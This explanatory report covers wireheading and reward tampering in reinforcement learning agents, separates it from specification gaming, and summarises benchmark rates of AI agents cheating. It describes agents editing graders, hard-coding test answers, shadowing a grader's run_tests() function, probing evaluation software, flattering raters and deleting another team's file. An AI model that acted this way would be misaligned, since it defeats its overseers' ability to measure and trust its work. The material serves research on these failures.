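# Wireheading in reinforcement learning agents

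## How a reinforcement learning agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Nobody shows it the right action. It tries something, receives a number, and over many attempts shifts towards whatever brought high numbers. Computers learned this way to play backgammon, Go and chess better than any person, and AI companies use related methods in the later stages of training language models. Wireheading is a failure in which the agent acts on the reward signal itself, or on the equipment that produces it, instead of bringing about the outcome its designers wanted the signal to track, much as a pupil might break into the school office and change a mark.

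The term "wireheading" comes from science fiction that drew on brain research. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, noticed that rats with an electrode in the septal area of the brain kept returning to the spot where they had received a current. They then trained rats to press a lever for short pulses of it. In later experiments, rats pressed several thousand times an hour for days, and some starved because they chose stimulation over food when both were available for only a limited time each day. The electrode directly stimulates reward circuitry that normally responds to things like food, water and sex. Larry Niven coined "wirehead" in his 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*, writing of addicts who run a current into their brains' pleasure centres and usually die because they neglect everything else. Writers on artificial intelligence borrowed the term for systems that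 interfere with their own reward channel.

### The loop, and a button on a wall

At each step, the agent observes its surroundings and chooses an action, then receives a new observation and a single number, the reward signal. The code or device that produces this number is the reward function. The agent's objective is to maximise its total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. In that case, each reward is multiplied by a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, so the quantity to maximise is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on.

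Everything the agent learns about better and worse starts from its reward. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and video games. If its reward function returned zero at every step, MuZero would produce random moves forever.

In a board game, the reward function is a few lines of code that check who won. The parts are easier to see in a physical example, such as a robot whose job is to tidy a room. From time to time a person looks in and, if the room is tidy, presses a button on the wall. A wire behind the wall carries the pulse to the robot's computer, where it sets a memory cell, the reward register, to 1. At all other times the register holds 0. The learning algorithm takes its reward only from this register. The robot also has a camera that can see the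 room, the person and the button. The camera is not connected to the register, so the robot sees a press and receives the reward for it by separate routes.

The chain from what the person cares about to the number the robot learns from has four links: the outcome (a tidy room), the button press, the wire, and the signal in the register. The button and the wire together are the reward function. Any link can fail to match the one before it. The person may press the button for a room that only looks tidy, or lean on it by accident. The wire may corrode. A computer fault may change the signal in the register without anyone pressing the button.

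The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning leaves most of this out. It treats anything the agent does not control absolutely as part of the environment. That includes the computation of reward, because the reward defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. This is accurate for Go, where no legal move alters the scoring. But a reward button and its wire are ordinary objects in a house, and a robot that can pick up socks can probably reach them.

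### Value functions and prediction errors

The robot may work for an hour with the register at 0. To choose between picking up a sock and standing still, it needs some estimate of where each will lead. It gets this from the value function, V(s), which is its learned estimate of the total discounted reward to come from situation s. A nearly tidy room gives no reward yet but has a high value, because a press usually follows soon.

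The agent learns V by comparing its own successive estimates. In situation s it expects V(s). It acts, receives a reward r, and finds itself in a new situation s', from which it expects V(s'). It now has a slightly better-informed figure for what s was worth, namely r + γV(s'). The gap between the new figure and the old one is the reward prediction error, which the technical literature also calls the temporal-difference error:

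error = r + γV(s') − V(s)

The agent then moves V(s) a fraction of the way towards the new figure by adding the error multiplied by a learning rate α. V(s) rises if the error is positive, meaning that things went better than predicted, and falls if it is negative.

A simple example has two situations, "one mug left on the desk" and "room tidy", with γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and both values starting at 0. On each attempt the robot puts the mug away, which brings no reward, and then the person presses the button, which brings a reward of 1 and ends the task. On the first attempt, putting the mug away gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so nothing changes. The press gives an error of 1 − 0 = 1, and the value of the tidy room rises to 0.5. On the second attempt, putting the mug away gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, because the tidy room now has a value of 0.5.

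| Attempt | Error when the mug goes away | V(one mug left) afterwards | Error at the press | V(room tidy) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| After many | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

Value has spread backwards from the press to the tidy room, and from there to the mug. With enough attempts it would reach the first sock. In the last row, the robot still receives a reward of 1 every time, but it now predicts that reward exactly, so the error is zero and the value function stops changing. Learning depends on how far the reward differs from the prediction, not on how large the reward is. If the person one day forgets to press, the error is 0 − 1 = −1, and the value of a tidy room drops to 0.5 in a single step.

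A table with one entry per situation is useful for teaching, but practical agents usually store V in a neural network, where one update changes the value of many similar situations together. What the agent learns then depends heavily on credit assignment, the rule that determines which features of a situation gain or lose value after an error.

### Model-free and model-based agents

The robot can do that calculation without knowing why presses follow tidying. An agent that works from learned values or habits alone is model-free. A model-based agent also learns a world model, a picture of how things work that it can use to predict the results of its plans.

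Byrnes describes the model-based design in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. The agent builds a predictive model of itself and its world from experience, and learns to predict its immediate rewards and longer-term value. It then takes the actions these models predict will go well. A key restriction in the definition is that the agent cannot query the real reward function about hypothetical situations and can only learn about it by observing it operate.

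The robot at the desk with the last mug decides what to do without using the register. Its world model predicts that taking the mug to the kitchen will leave the room tidy and that dropping it will break it. The value function scores both outcomes and gives the tidy room the higher score, so the robot heads for the kitchen. Reward influenced this decision earlier, by shaping the value function.

The distinction between the two designs is less clear in practice, because a large enough model-free network might learn to plan ahead internally. Byrnes points out that there is no need to guess whether a model-based agent plans, because its programmers built planning into the architecture.

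The distinction between model-free and model-based agents matters for wireheading because a world model can cover anything the agent has evidence about, including the button, the wire, the register and the agent's own program. A model-based robot might work out what the wire does before disturbing it, which is the only way a model-free robot could find out.

### Learning that continues during use

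In continuous online learning, an agent keeps updating its value function while it acts. Developers can instead train the agent, freeze it, and deploy the frozen version, which no longer learns.

Suppose a mouse gnaws through the insulation behind the wall and the reward register sticks at 1 all afternoon. A robot whose learning is frozen goes on tidying as before, because the reward no longer updates anything. A robot that is still learning gets a positive prediction error at every step, whatever it is doing. If it is standing idle beside the desk, its estimate of the value of standing there rises. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the estimate climbs towards 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, compared with a value of 1 for a properly tidied room.

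Today's language models normally have frozen weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers adjust a model's weights (the numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons influence one another) in large batches before release, and telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change them. This is partly because new training tends to overwrite what a network has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A model can still use what it has read earlier in the same session, and some researchers think this will make it unnecessary to update the weights after release. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes their case in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, although he is persuaded that learning on the job is the next breakthrough. They argue that if an employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps a model could hold six months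 of experience in its working text.

A deeper difference, according to Byrnes, is that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating human text, whereas a brain-like agent would get both its abilities and its motives from reward. Byrnes therefore considers good behaviour in language models poor evidence of how a brain-like agent would behave.

### The "era of experience"

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the best-known case for building agents that never stop learning. It argues that training on human data is reaching its limits and that the next advances will come from agents that learn from their own interaction with the world. Such an agent would learn from one long stream of experience instead of short, separate conversations, and would plan with a world model that it corrects as it goes. Its rewards would be "grounded", meaning that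 they come from the measured consequences of its actions instead of a human judge's opinion of an action in advance. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate, sleep and step count, and a language tutor from exam results.

An assistant that learns from a user's fitness would receive its reward through a wristband, a phone and some software, and with access to the phone it could affect them. Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase certain risks, but they also see a safeguard in it. Users' feedback could adjust the reward function over time, so that people correct a badly chosen reward before it does much damage. Silver and Sutton don't guarantee perfect alignment, and the safeguard depends on the feedback continuing to reach the reward function intact.

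Silver and Sutton have since founded companies on the idea. Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, which aims for an "endlessly learning superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Sutton set up Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

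Others are less optimistic about forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and describes work in which training a language model on successive tasks weakened its general ability, instruction-following and safety training. It also finds that the field has widened, with much recent work leaving the weights unchanged and letting a system accumulate memories and reusable skills outside the network.

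Some groups do change the weights. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model write its own training material and then train on it. In November 2026 Jiajun Fan and colleagues presented a model that adjusts its own weights. The hard part is finding which of the 27 billion weights to change. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, recounts that they tested the model by giving it a damaged version to repair. Not all of these methods learn from reward. The method in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) extracts lessons from the text of a model's past interactions and needs no reward function on the developer's side, so a model could keep learning in use without anything that corresponds to the button and the wire.

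Commercial models still ship with fixed weights. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* points out that developers evaluate a model before release because it will not change afterwards. If a model kept learning after release, the same tests would describe it only as it was when the developers ran them.

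## What wireheading means

A reward register can get stuck at 1 because a mouse gnaws through the wire behind the wall, or because a robot opens the wall and connects the wire to a battery. The robot is wireheading, but it is less clear what to call the mouse's damage. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar distinction with two examples. In the first, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward, which the paper classes as a sensory error. In the second, an intelligent agent hijacks its reward channel and gives itself the maximum reward, and the paper uses the term wireheading only for this case.

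Mathematically they treat both as the same problem. Every state s has a true reward, which is the number the designers intend for it, and an observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. A corruption function C connects the two:

observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s))

Where the sensor works, C_s returns the true reward unchanged. In the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward is, so a robot that has tidied nothing has a true reward of 0 and an observed reward of 1. An agent that hijacks its reward channel creates the same mismatch. But corrupted reward is a much broader class than wireheading, because the notation also covers a boat-racing program that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets while it lost every race, even though nothing in the game's scoring had broken.

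An agent can't tell from its reward signal alone whether the signal matches what its designers wanted. Everitt and colleagues prove this for the case where any true reward function and any corruption function are possible. They measure an agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew both functions. They show that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest that any agent could have. For example, if a robot receives a reward of 1 for standing in the shower and 1 for baking a cake, and either reward might be false, it can't tell from the numbers which one is. A definition of wireheading therefore has to refer to the outcome the designers wanted, as well as to the signal.

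An agent wireheads when it acts on its reward signal, or on the machinery that produces the signal, so that the signal no longer tracks the intended outcome. The mouse's damage is not wireheading because the robot did nothing to cause it. A robot that kicks the socks under the bed before the person looks in is specification gaming rather than wireheading, because the button and wire still work as built. A robot that repairs corrosion on the wire does act on the machinery, but this is not wireheading either, because the signal then tracks tidiness better than before.

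*Defining AI wireheading* (Armstrong, 2019) limits the "machinery that produces the signal" to a narrow measurement channel, a part of the world much smaller than the thing it measures. On this account, an agent wireheads if it manipulates such a channel instead of moving towards the goal, and the channel then fails to measure the goal.

Armstrong's test case is a weather-controlling AI that receives reward for raising air pressure. It clearly wireheads if it rewrites its reward counter, takes control of the world's barometers, or threatens the people who control its reward signal. Building a small dome around each barometer and pumping in air also counts. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a disaster, but it is not wireheading, because the pressure really would rise everywhere. Armstrong then imagines the domes growing until they merge into one dome around the planet, which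 shows that there is no sharp line between wireheading and other behavior. One reader replied that the intermediate cases may not matter much, since no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes.

Whether a behavior counts as wireheading also depends on what the designers want. If two programs compete for the highest score in a game, and nobody minds how they get it, a program that takes control of the scoreboard is not wireheading, because it is doing what the designers wanted.

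### Tampering with the reward function and with its inputs

The formal literature mostly uses the term reward tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) divides it into two types, according to what the agent interferes with.

Reward function tampering changes the device or program that turns information about the world into a number. The designers of a reward function assume that certain conditions will hold, for instance that only the button feeds the register. An agent tampers if it influences the reward function by making one of those conditions fail, as the robot does when it connects the wire to a battery.

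Input tampering falsifies what goes into the device without changing the device itself. If the robot wedges a heavy book against the button, the button and wire still work and every pulse comes from a real press, but a press no longer means that a person found the room tidy. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

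The boundary between input tampering and function tampering depends on where an observer draws the edge of the reward function, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Bribing the person to press the button is input tampering if the reward function is only the button and wire, but function tampering if it includes the person's judgement. In many current systems, developers train the reward function on people's feedback, so an agent that influences the feedback changes the reward function indirectly. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering and classify it as function tampering.

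Writers disagree about which of these acts should be called wireheading. The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves the word for direct interference with the reward signal, such as setting the reward register, and lists tampering with the reward function and with its inputs separately. Other uses are wider. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, applies it to any tampering with the agent's own reward channel, including an experiment on simulated agents that Metoyer classes as input tampering. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, define it as manipulating the measurement process. They distinguish it from a misspecified reward because the remedies differ. A reward function that measures the wrong thing needs a better specification, whereas wireheading requires a system in which the agent cannot gain control of its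 reward signal.

Even the original rats have no settled classification. Everitt and colleagues list them under function tampering, since the electrode acts directly on the reward circuitry. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, says their exact counterpart is an agent with a delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent control its own observations. Everitt and colleagues list the delusion box under input tampering. Hibbard adds that an agent with no reward signal has no such close counterpart to the rats.

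Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, divide the possibilities more finely, into six. Their scheme also shows when each kind of interference would increase the agent's reward. The robot's camera has no connection to the register, so nothing the robot does to the camera can raise its reward directly. Interfering with the camera could raise the reward if the robot's makers replaced the button with a program that scores the camera images, or with one that scores the robot's estimate of how tidy the room is.

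| What the agent changes | What the tidying robot might do | When this raises the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Write a 1 into the register | In any of these designs |
| Reward function | Replace the scoring program with one that gives every room a 1 | In any of these designs |
| Observation | Feed the program a stored picture of a tidy room | When reward depends on observations |
| Observation function | Alter the camera software so that every scene comes out tidy | When reward depends on observations |
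| Belief | Edit the memory that holds its estimate of the room | When reward depends on beliefs |
| Belief update | Rewrite the routine that turns evidence into estimates, so that all evidence points to a tidy room | When reward depends on beliefs |

Majha and colleagues also propose a formal definition. They compare an agent that can affect only the outside world with one that can also reach its own rewards, observations or beliefs. If the possible policies differ between the two, the second agent is wirehead-vulnerable. If the two sets of policies have nothing in common, it is strongly wirehead-vulnerable and always wireheads. They admit that this definition wrongly counts an agent that corrects its designers' mistake as wireheading. The robot that repairs its own wire is such a case, which is a good reason to keep the intended outcome in the definition.

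### An event, a behaviour or a motive

People also use "wireheading" for things that happen to an agent, things it does and things it wants. AISafety.info's *What is “wireheading”?* uses the word for an event. It describes a hypothetical counter in the agent's head that determines how satisfied the agent is. Wireheading occurs when something raises that counter directly, whether it is a technician, a power surge or the mouse.

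The definition above describes a behaviour, since the agent itself has to cause the mismatch, but the agent does not have to understand what it is doing. A robot might back into the wall while vacuuming, pinch the cable and send a pulse to the register. If it is still learning, it gets a positive prediction error and becomes more likely to back into the wall again. Metoyer gave simulated agents an action that reset their artificial needs and so brought a reward. Almost none of them then learned their task, but their choices stayed close to random. Metoyer also calculated that the best policy under that reward was to use the reset once or twice and still finish the task. These agents tampered with their reward, but they do not seem to have been following a plan to maximise it.

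A motive is a matter of how the agent chooses. In a model-based agent, "wanting" can have a fairly definite meaning. The agent wants the reward signal if its value function gives a plan a high score because the world model predicts a higher signal. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes treats desires this way, as working parts of the algorithm and not merely a description of how the agent appears to behave. He then distinguishes two strengths of wireheading motive:

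- A weak wireheading drive is a desire for more reward "other things equal". The agent also cares about other things and will trade reward against them.
- A strong wireheading drive is a desire for more reward and for nothing else in the universe.

A tidying robot with a weak drive to wirehead might short the wire when it had nothing else to do, but not if that meant leaving broken glass on the floor. With a strong drive, it would tidy only as long as tidying was its best route to reward. Byrnes thinks almost all people have something like a weak drive and not a strong one, since we like to feel good but usually care about other things too. He qualifies the comparison because feelings of pleasure may have a complicated relationship to the signal that trains the brain.

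An agent's behaviour doesn't reliably show whether it has a wireheading drive. Suppose a robot values presses of the button, and grabs the button so that it can press it all day. The signal no longer tracks tidiness, and the robot caused this, but the register may play no part in its plans. In that case it has no wireheading drive in Byrnes's sense. A robot with a strong wireheading drive will still tidy well if it cannot reach the button or open the wall, because tidying is then its only way to get reward. A single act of tampering is therefore weak evidence that an agent wants reward for its own sake, and a spotless record is weak evidence that it doesn't if the agent had little chance to tamper.

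"Wireheading" can also refer to a different problem, in which an AI stimulates people's pleasure. In some thought experiments, a powerful AI with a simple goal such as "make humans happy" achieves it this way. AISafety.info gives the example of an AI pumping people full of heroin. Such an AI may leave its own reward machinery untouched. The rest of this report uses "wireheading" only for what an agent does to its own reward.

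### Three hard cases

Suppose the robot in the shower first goes in to pick up a towel, and the water shorts its sensor. That is an accident, not yet a learned behaviour. But if the robot keeps learning, it now assigns the shower a high value and goes back. From the second visit on, its own learned action breaks the sensor, so its behaviour meets the definition even if its world model contains nothing about sensors or water. The 2017 classification is stricter. Its wireheading example specifies an intelligent agent, which suggests that Everitt and colleagues had deliberate interference in mind.

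Majha and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that receives a negative reward whenever it sees disorder, and so has a reason to block its camera. This looks like input tampering, but it is hard to say why, because a camera covered with tape still shows exactly what is in front of it. So does a camera facing a photograph of a clean room. The tape and the photograph change the relationship between the image and the mess, so a test for input tampering has to concern the features that matter for the task, not the state of the world as a whole.

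Designers expect some variation in how much mess a robot sees, because it has to turn its head. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only if it goes beyond the range the designers intended, and they concede that the underlying relationship is "somewhat loosely defined". Tape over the lens is outside any sensible range. A robot that spends the day staring at the one clean corner is harder to classify, because each of its movements is normal. It would help if the designers had said beforehand how often the camera should sweep the room.

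The robot has some reason not to cover the scoring program's camera if it steers by the same one, since it could not easily find the kitchen without it. If the scoring program has a separate camera, the robot can cover that one and lose nothing it needs, so it has a stronger incentive to tamper.

An agent that flatters the person who scores it is the hardest of these cases to classify. Armstrong counts threats against human scorers as clear wireheading, because the scorers' reports are a narrow channel. Flattery influences the same channel more gently, and people flatter each other without anyone suspecting sabotage. One commenter on Armstrong's post includes a user's preferences among the things an agent might tamper with. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms already do something similar by influencing users' emotions to get more "likes". They would count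 this as reward tampering if the hypothesis is true and the algorithms are meant to serve useful content.

The problem can arise without a human evaluator. Africa and Ting trained language models to write an answer, grade it themselves and receive the grade as reward, so a model could simply give itself full marks. But a high grade alone does not prove that the model learned to inflate its grades for the reward. When the grades did not affect reward in a comparison condition, the models still overrated their summaries, though by less, so part of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence.

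To decide whether a robot that flatters a person into pressing its reward button is wireheading, I would look at what the press was meant to measure. If it was meant to measure tidiness, and compliments now earn presses in a filthy room, the robot has interfered with the instrument that measures its work, and "wireheading" is a fair word for that. If the robot's makers only wanted the person to be cheerful, the press still tracks what they wanted, and the robot is doing its job.

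## How wireheading differs from gaming a specified objective

A cleaning robot that kicks socks under the bed before a person looks in is engaged in specification gaming, because it exploits a rule that rewards rooms for looking tidy. A robot that opens the wall and shorts the wire to its reward register is wireheading, because it bypasses the rule. Both robots end up with the same undeserved reward of 1.

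Comparing three numbers precisely distinguishes wireheading from gaming a specified objective. The intended reward is what the designers would want to give the robot for its behavior. The specified reward is what the reward function, working as built, gives for that behavior. The received reward is the number stored in the register. In this example, the reward function gives a reward of 1 for any press of the button.

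| What the robot does | Intended | Specified | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidies the room, and the person presses the button | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kicks the socks under the bed, and the person presses the button | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Presses the button itself in an untidy room | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shorts the wire in an untidy room | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In specification gaming, the specified reward differs from the intended one, while in wireheading, the received reward differs from the specified one. The corrupted-reward notation of Everitt and colleagues has only a true and an observed reward, so it does not distinguish hiding socks to game the objective from shorting the wire that carries the reward.

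Whether behaviour counts as gaming, like whether it counts as wireheading, depends on what the designers or users want. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for cheating by AI agents, gives the example of an agent that consults an existing proof. This is sensible if the user only needs the proof, but cheating if the user is assessing whether the agent can find one itself.

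### The red button

Steven Byrnes illustrates the difference with an agent that receives a reward of +1 for every press of a big red button on the wall. An agent that can see the button will probably come to want it pressed, and will seize control of it if possible. This is gaming, because the rule rewards presses regardless of who makes them. The agent could also wirehead by opening the wall and shorting the button's wire, but it will not necessarily want to, even if it understands the wiring perfectly well. Its value function has learned to rate presses highly, and shorting the wire produces no presses. Byrnes's claim applies only to an agent that has not yet tried this, because shorting the wire once would update its value function and make it want to do it again.

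He concludes that specification gaming is broader than wireheading. If gaming by definition leaves the reward machinery intact, wireheading cannot be a kind of gaming, so the claim makes most sense if it means that more agents are prone to gaming than to wireheading. To game the red-button rule, an agent needs only to want presses and be able to reach the button. To wirehead, it also has to interfere with equipment it may never have cared about, either by accident or because it wants the signal. Preventing an agent from tampering with that equipment would therefore not stop it from gaming the rule.

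Byrnes also calls the agent's indifference to the wire an example of goal misgeneralisation. An agent that had learned to pursue whatever raises the reward signal would short the wire, because that would produce reward continuously. This agent has learned to pursue button presses, which coincided with the signal during training. Goal misgeneralisation is usually harmful, but here it stops the robot from tampering with the wire, though not from pressing the button.

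The same mechanism can produce behaviour that is neither gaming nor wireheading. A robot might come to value the sound of the person's footsteps because they always came before a press. It might then ring the doorbell all afternoon to hear them. The robot has the wrong goal, but it collects no undeserved reward. This is goal misgeneralisation, which describes what an agent pursues, whereas gaming and wireheading describe how it gets reward.

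### Competing uses of "reward hacking"

Much of the confusion between wireheading and gaming a specified objective comes from the phrase "reward hacking", which people use for both hard-coding test answers and rewriting reward functions. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner traces this to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, whose definition covered two different behaviours. Turner calls one of them reward optimisation, in which an AI tries to raise the numerical reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting its reward function to always return the largest possible number. He calls the other specification gaming, such as writing a program that outputs the expected answer to each test. Turner thinks nearly all the "reward hacking" seen in language models is specification gaming. He wanted to separate the two partly because readers had taken such cases as evidence against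 his thesis that training does not, by itself, make reward an agent's goal.

Turner's distinction is not quite the same as the one between gaming and wireheading, because it depends on motive. The robot that has a strong wireheading drive but cannot reach the button is a reward optimiser, even though it does not wirehead. Wireheading also occurs without reward optimisation, as in the robot that learned to pinch its cable while vacuuming.

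Africa and Ting instead classify wireheading as a subset of reward hacking. They describe reward hacking as exploiting a reward function that "correctly measures what it was designed to measure" but captures the goal poorly, while wireheading manipulates the measurement. Taken literally, these descriptions exclude each other, because a manipulated measurement is no longer correct. Wireheading is a subset only if reward hacking means getting any undeserved reward, which is how most people use the phrase.

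Other researchers define specification gaming broadly enough to include wireheading. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count any action that scores highly on an evaluation function but that the developers or users did not intend, which includes shorting the wire. They also note that some writers reserve "reward hacking" for exploits during training, while others use it for exploits of an evaluation function at any time.

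*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of experiments on AI systems escaping human control, groups two studies under "reward hacking". One found reasoning models gaming specifications, and the other found models rewriting their own reward functions in fewer than 1% of trials. The review rightly treats these behaviours as related but distinct. A reader who saw only the heading might mistake evidence of specification gaming, which is common, for evidence that models rewrite their reward functions.

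### Eight cases

To sort a case, one has to know what the reward function is, so the table states it each time.

| Case | Reward function | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding test answers | Pays when a program passes a fixed set of tests | Specification gaming | The tests run properly and the program passes them, though it would fail on other inputs |
| Looping for points | Pays for targets hit in a boat race | Specification gaming | The game counts every hit correctly, but the designers wanted the boat to win |
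| Seizing the button | Pays for any press | Specification gaming | A press really happens, and the rule leaves open who makes it |
| Coercing the presser | Pays when the person judges the room tidy and presses to record it | Wireheading | The press no longer reports the person's judgement |
| Shorting the wire | Pays for any press | Wireheading | The register records a press that did not happen |
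| Editing a grading script | A script that counts correct answers | Wireheading | The script no longer counts correct answers |
| Playing a video to a camera | A program that scores camera images of the room | Wireheading, through the inputs | The program works, but its images no longer show the room |
| Flattering a rater | A customer's rating of the agent's help | Disputed | The rating is genuine, but the flattery may have spoiled the judgement behind it |

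The looping boat comes from OpenAI's 2016 post *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, about what happens when designers misspecify a reward function. The boat remains the standard example of gaming because the fault is clearly in the scoring rule.

The entries for seizing the button and coercing the presser depend on what the reward function rewards. If it rewards any press, a robot that threatens the person into pressing is gaming the objective. If it rewards the person's judgement, a robot that presses the button itself has forged that judgement, which is wireheading. Everitt and colleagues lean towards the second, stricter reading, since they count a heavy object on the button as input tampering. Byrnes's verdict on the red button is right for the rule as he states it, but designers seldom write down whether the person is part of the reward function.

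Flattery is a harder case because it changes the person's judgement. A threatened person knows that the room is filthy and rewards the robot anyway, whereas a flattered one may sincerely think the robot has done well. Phan and colleagues measured a milder form of flattery by asking agents for the probability of an uncertain event, with and without a remark that revealed the user's view. The agents moved towards the user's view by 9% to 35% of the distance available on the probability scale. No rater was rewarding them, so this shows a habit of agreeing and not necessarily an attempt to influence a score.

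### When the grader is part of the environment

A coding agent often works in the same folder as the tests used to grade it, and can get the same passing grade by gaming the tests or by tampering with them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a programming benchmark with this setup. The agent can game the tests by writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns their answers, or tamper with them by editing the testing files. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) gives agents machine-learning tasks graded by a single test score, and separately tracks whether the agent has altered the code that computes the score.

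Some exploits fit both descriptions. Suppose a grader loads the agent's file and then calls a function named run_tests(). If the agent's file contains a function of that name, the grader runs the agent's version, which can report success without testing anything. This resembles gaming because the grader's code is unchanged and still calls whatever run_tests() it finds, as its makers wrote it to do. But its makers assumed that the tests would be theirs, and the agent has made that assumption false. By the definition Everitt and colleagues use, this is tampering with the reward function, which is the better description because the grader no longer measures the program.

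Changing the grader is not always misconduct, either. In one setting from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the model must write a program that passes several tests, one of which expects a wrong answer. They count a model as gaming if its program passes all of them. A model that corrected the faulty test and told the user would be altering its own grader but doing what the user wanted, as the robot does when it repairs a corroded wire. Phan and colleagues avoided obviously broken graders in their benchmark because agents might reasonably try to fix them.

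Africa and Ting propose a formal line. In their model the agent's reward depends on an observation o, and the observation depends on the state of the world s' that follows an action a. An action is task-focused if it affects the observation only by changing the state:

O(o | s', a) = O(o | s')

Here O is the probability of each observation. The agent wireheads when it exploits an action that influences the observation other than by changing the state of the world. A model that writes its own grade is a clear example, because it can choose the grade whatever the quality of its answer. Shorting a wire is harder to classify. If the description of the state includes the wire, then "wire shorted" is one more state of the world, and shorting it satisfies the equation as well as picking up a sock does. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand which parts of the world belong to the task and which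 to the measuring equipment.

The classification of one of Africa and Ting's own examples depends on that decision. A robotic gripper learned to place itself between a camera and an object, so that it appeared to have grasped the object. They list this as ordinary reward hacking, and the gripper's position is certainly part of the state. But the trick works by giving the camera a misleading view, much as a video would.

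An agent may also influence when a measurement takes place without altering the measurement itself. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had models act as customer service agents, with instructions to send every customer a link for rating the conversation. They counted it as gaming when a model withheld the link more often from a hostile customer than from a friendly one. The ratings that arrive are genuine, but their average is no longer an accurate measure of the service. The tidying robot could do the same by locking the door whenever the room was messy.

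Finally, an agent can use the grading system without altering it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes cybersecurity tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters. Some models probed the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the string. A grader that leaks the answer still marks correctly, so this is gaming, although an agent would need the same skills to rewrite the grader.

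### How common gaming is now

Current agents cheat often, at rates that vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The December 2026 figures range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, with Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are quite uncertain, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

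Some of this may be tampering. According to Faisal, Gray Swan's test covers agents that tamper with the scorer, agents that reach a goal in a way that undermines it, and agents that cross a boundary they should respect. In the one case Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, but it did not tamper with the scorer. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% rate combines all three kinds of cheating, so it doesn't measure how often the model tampers with scorers.

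Phan and colleagues' benchmark gives higher rates, from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Its tasks plant a clue to something the agent should not use, such as an answer key or a colleague's work. None of the ten categories has changing the grader as its main cheating act. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next step. Failed attempts count, so the rates measure willingness to cheat more than success at it. The rates also depend heavily on the software through which the agent works. Muse Spark 1.3 went from 41.6% to 96.6% when Phan and colleagues replaced its developer's software with a general-purpose alternative.

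The UK institute likewise found that every model it checked for cheating attempted it some of the time. It saw no clear trend with capability and suspects that training methods matter more. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested the effect of training directly by comparing four openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. All four gamed their specifications more often after the training, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding tasks and 43% in other tasks, possibly because developers use so many coding tasks in training.

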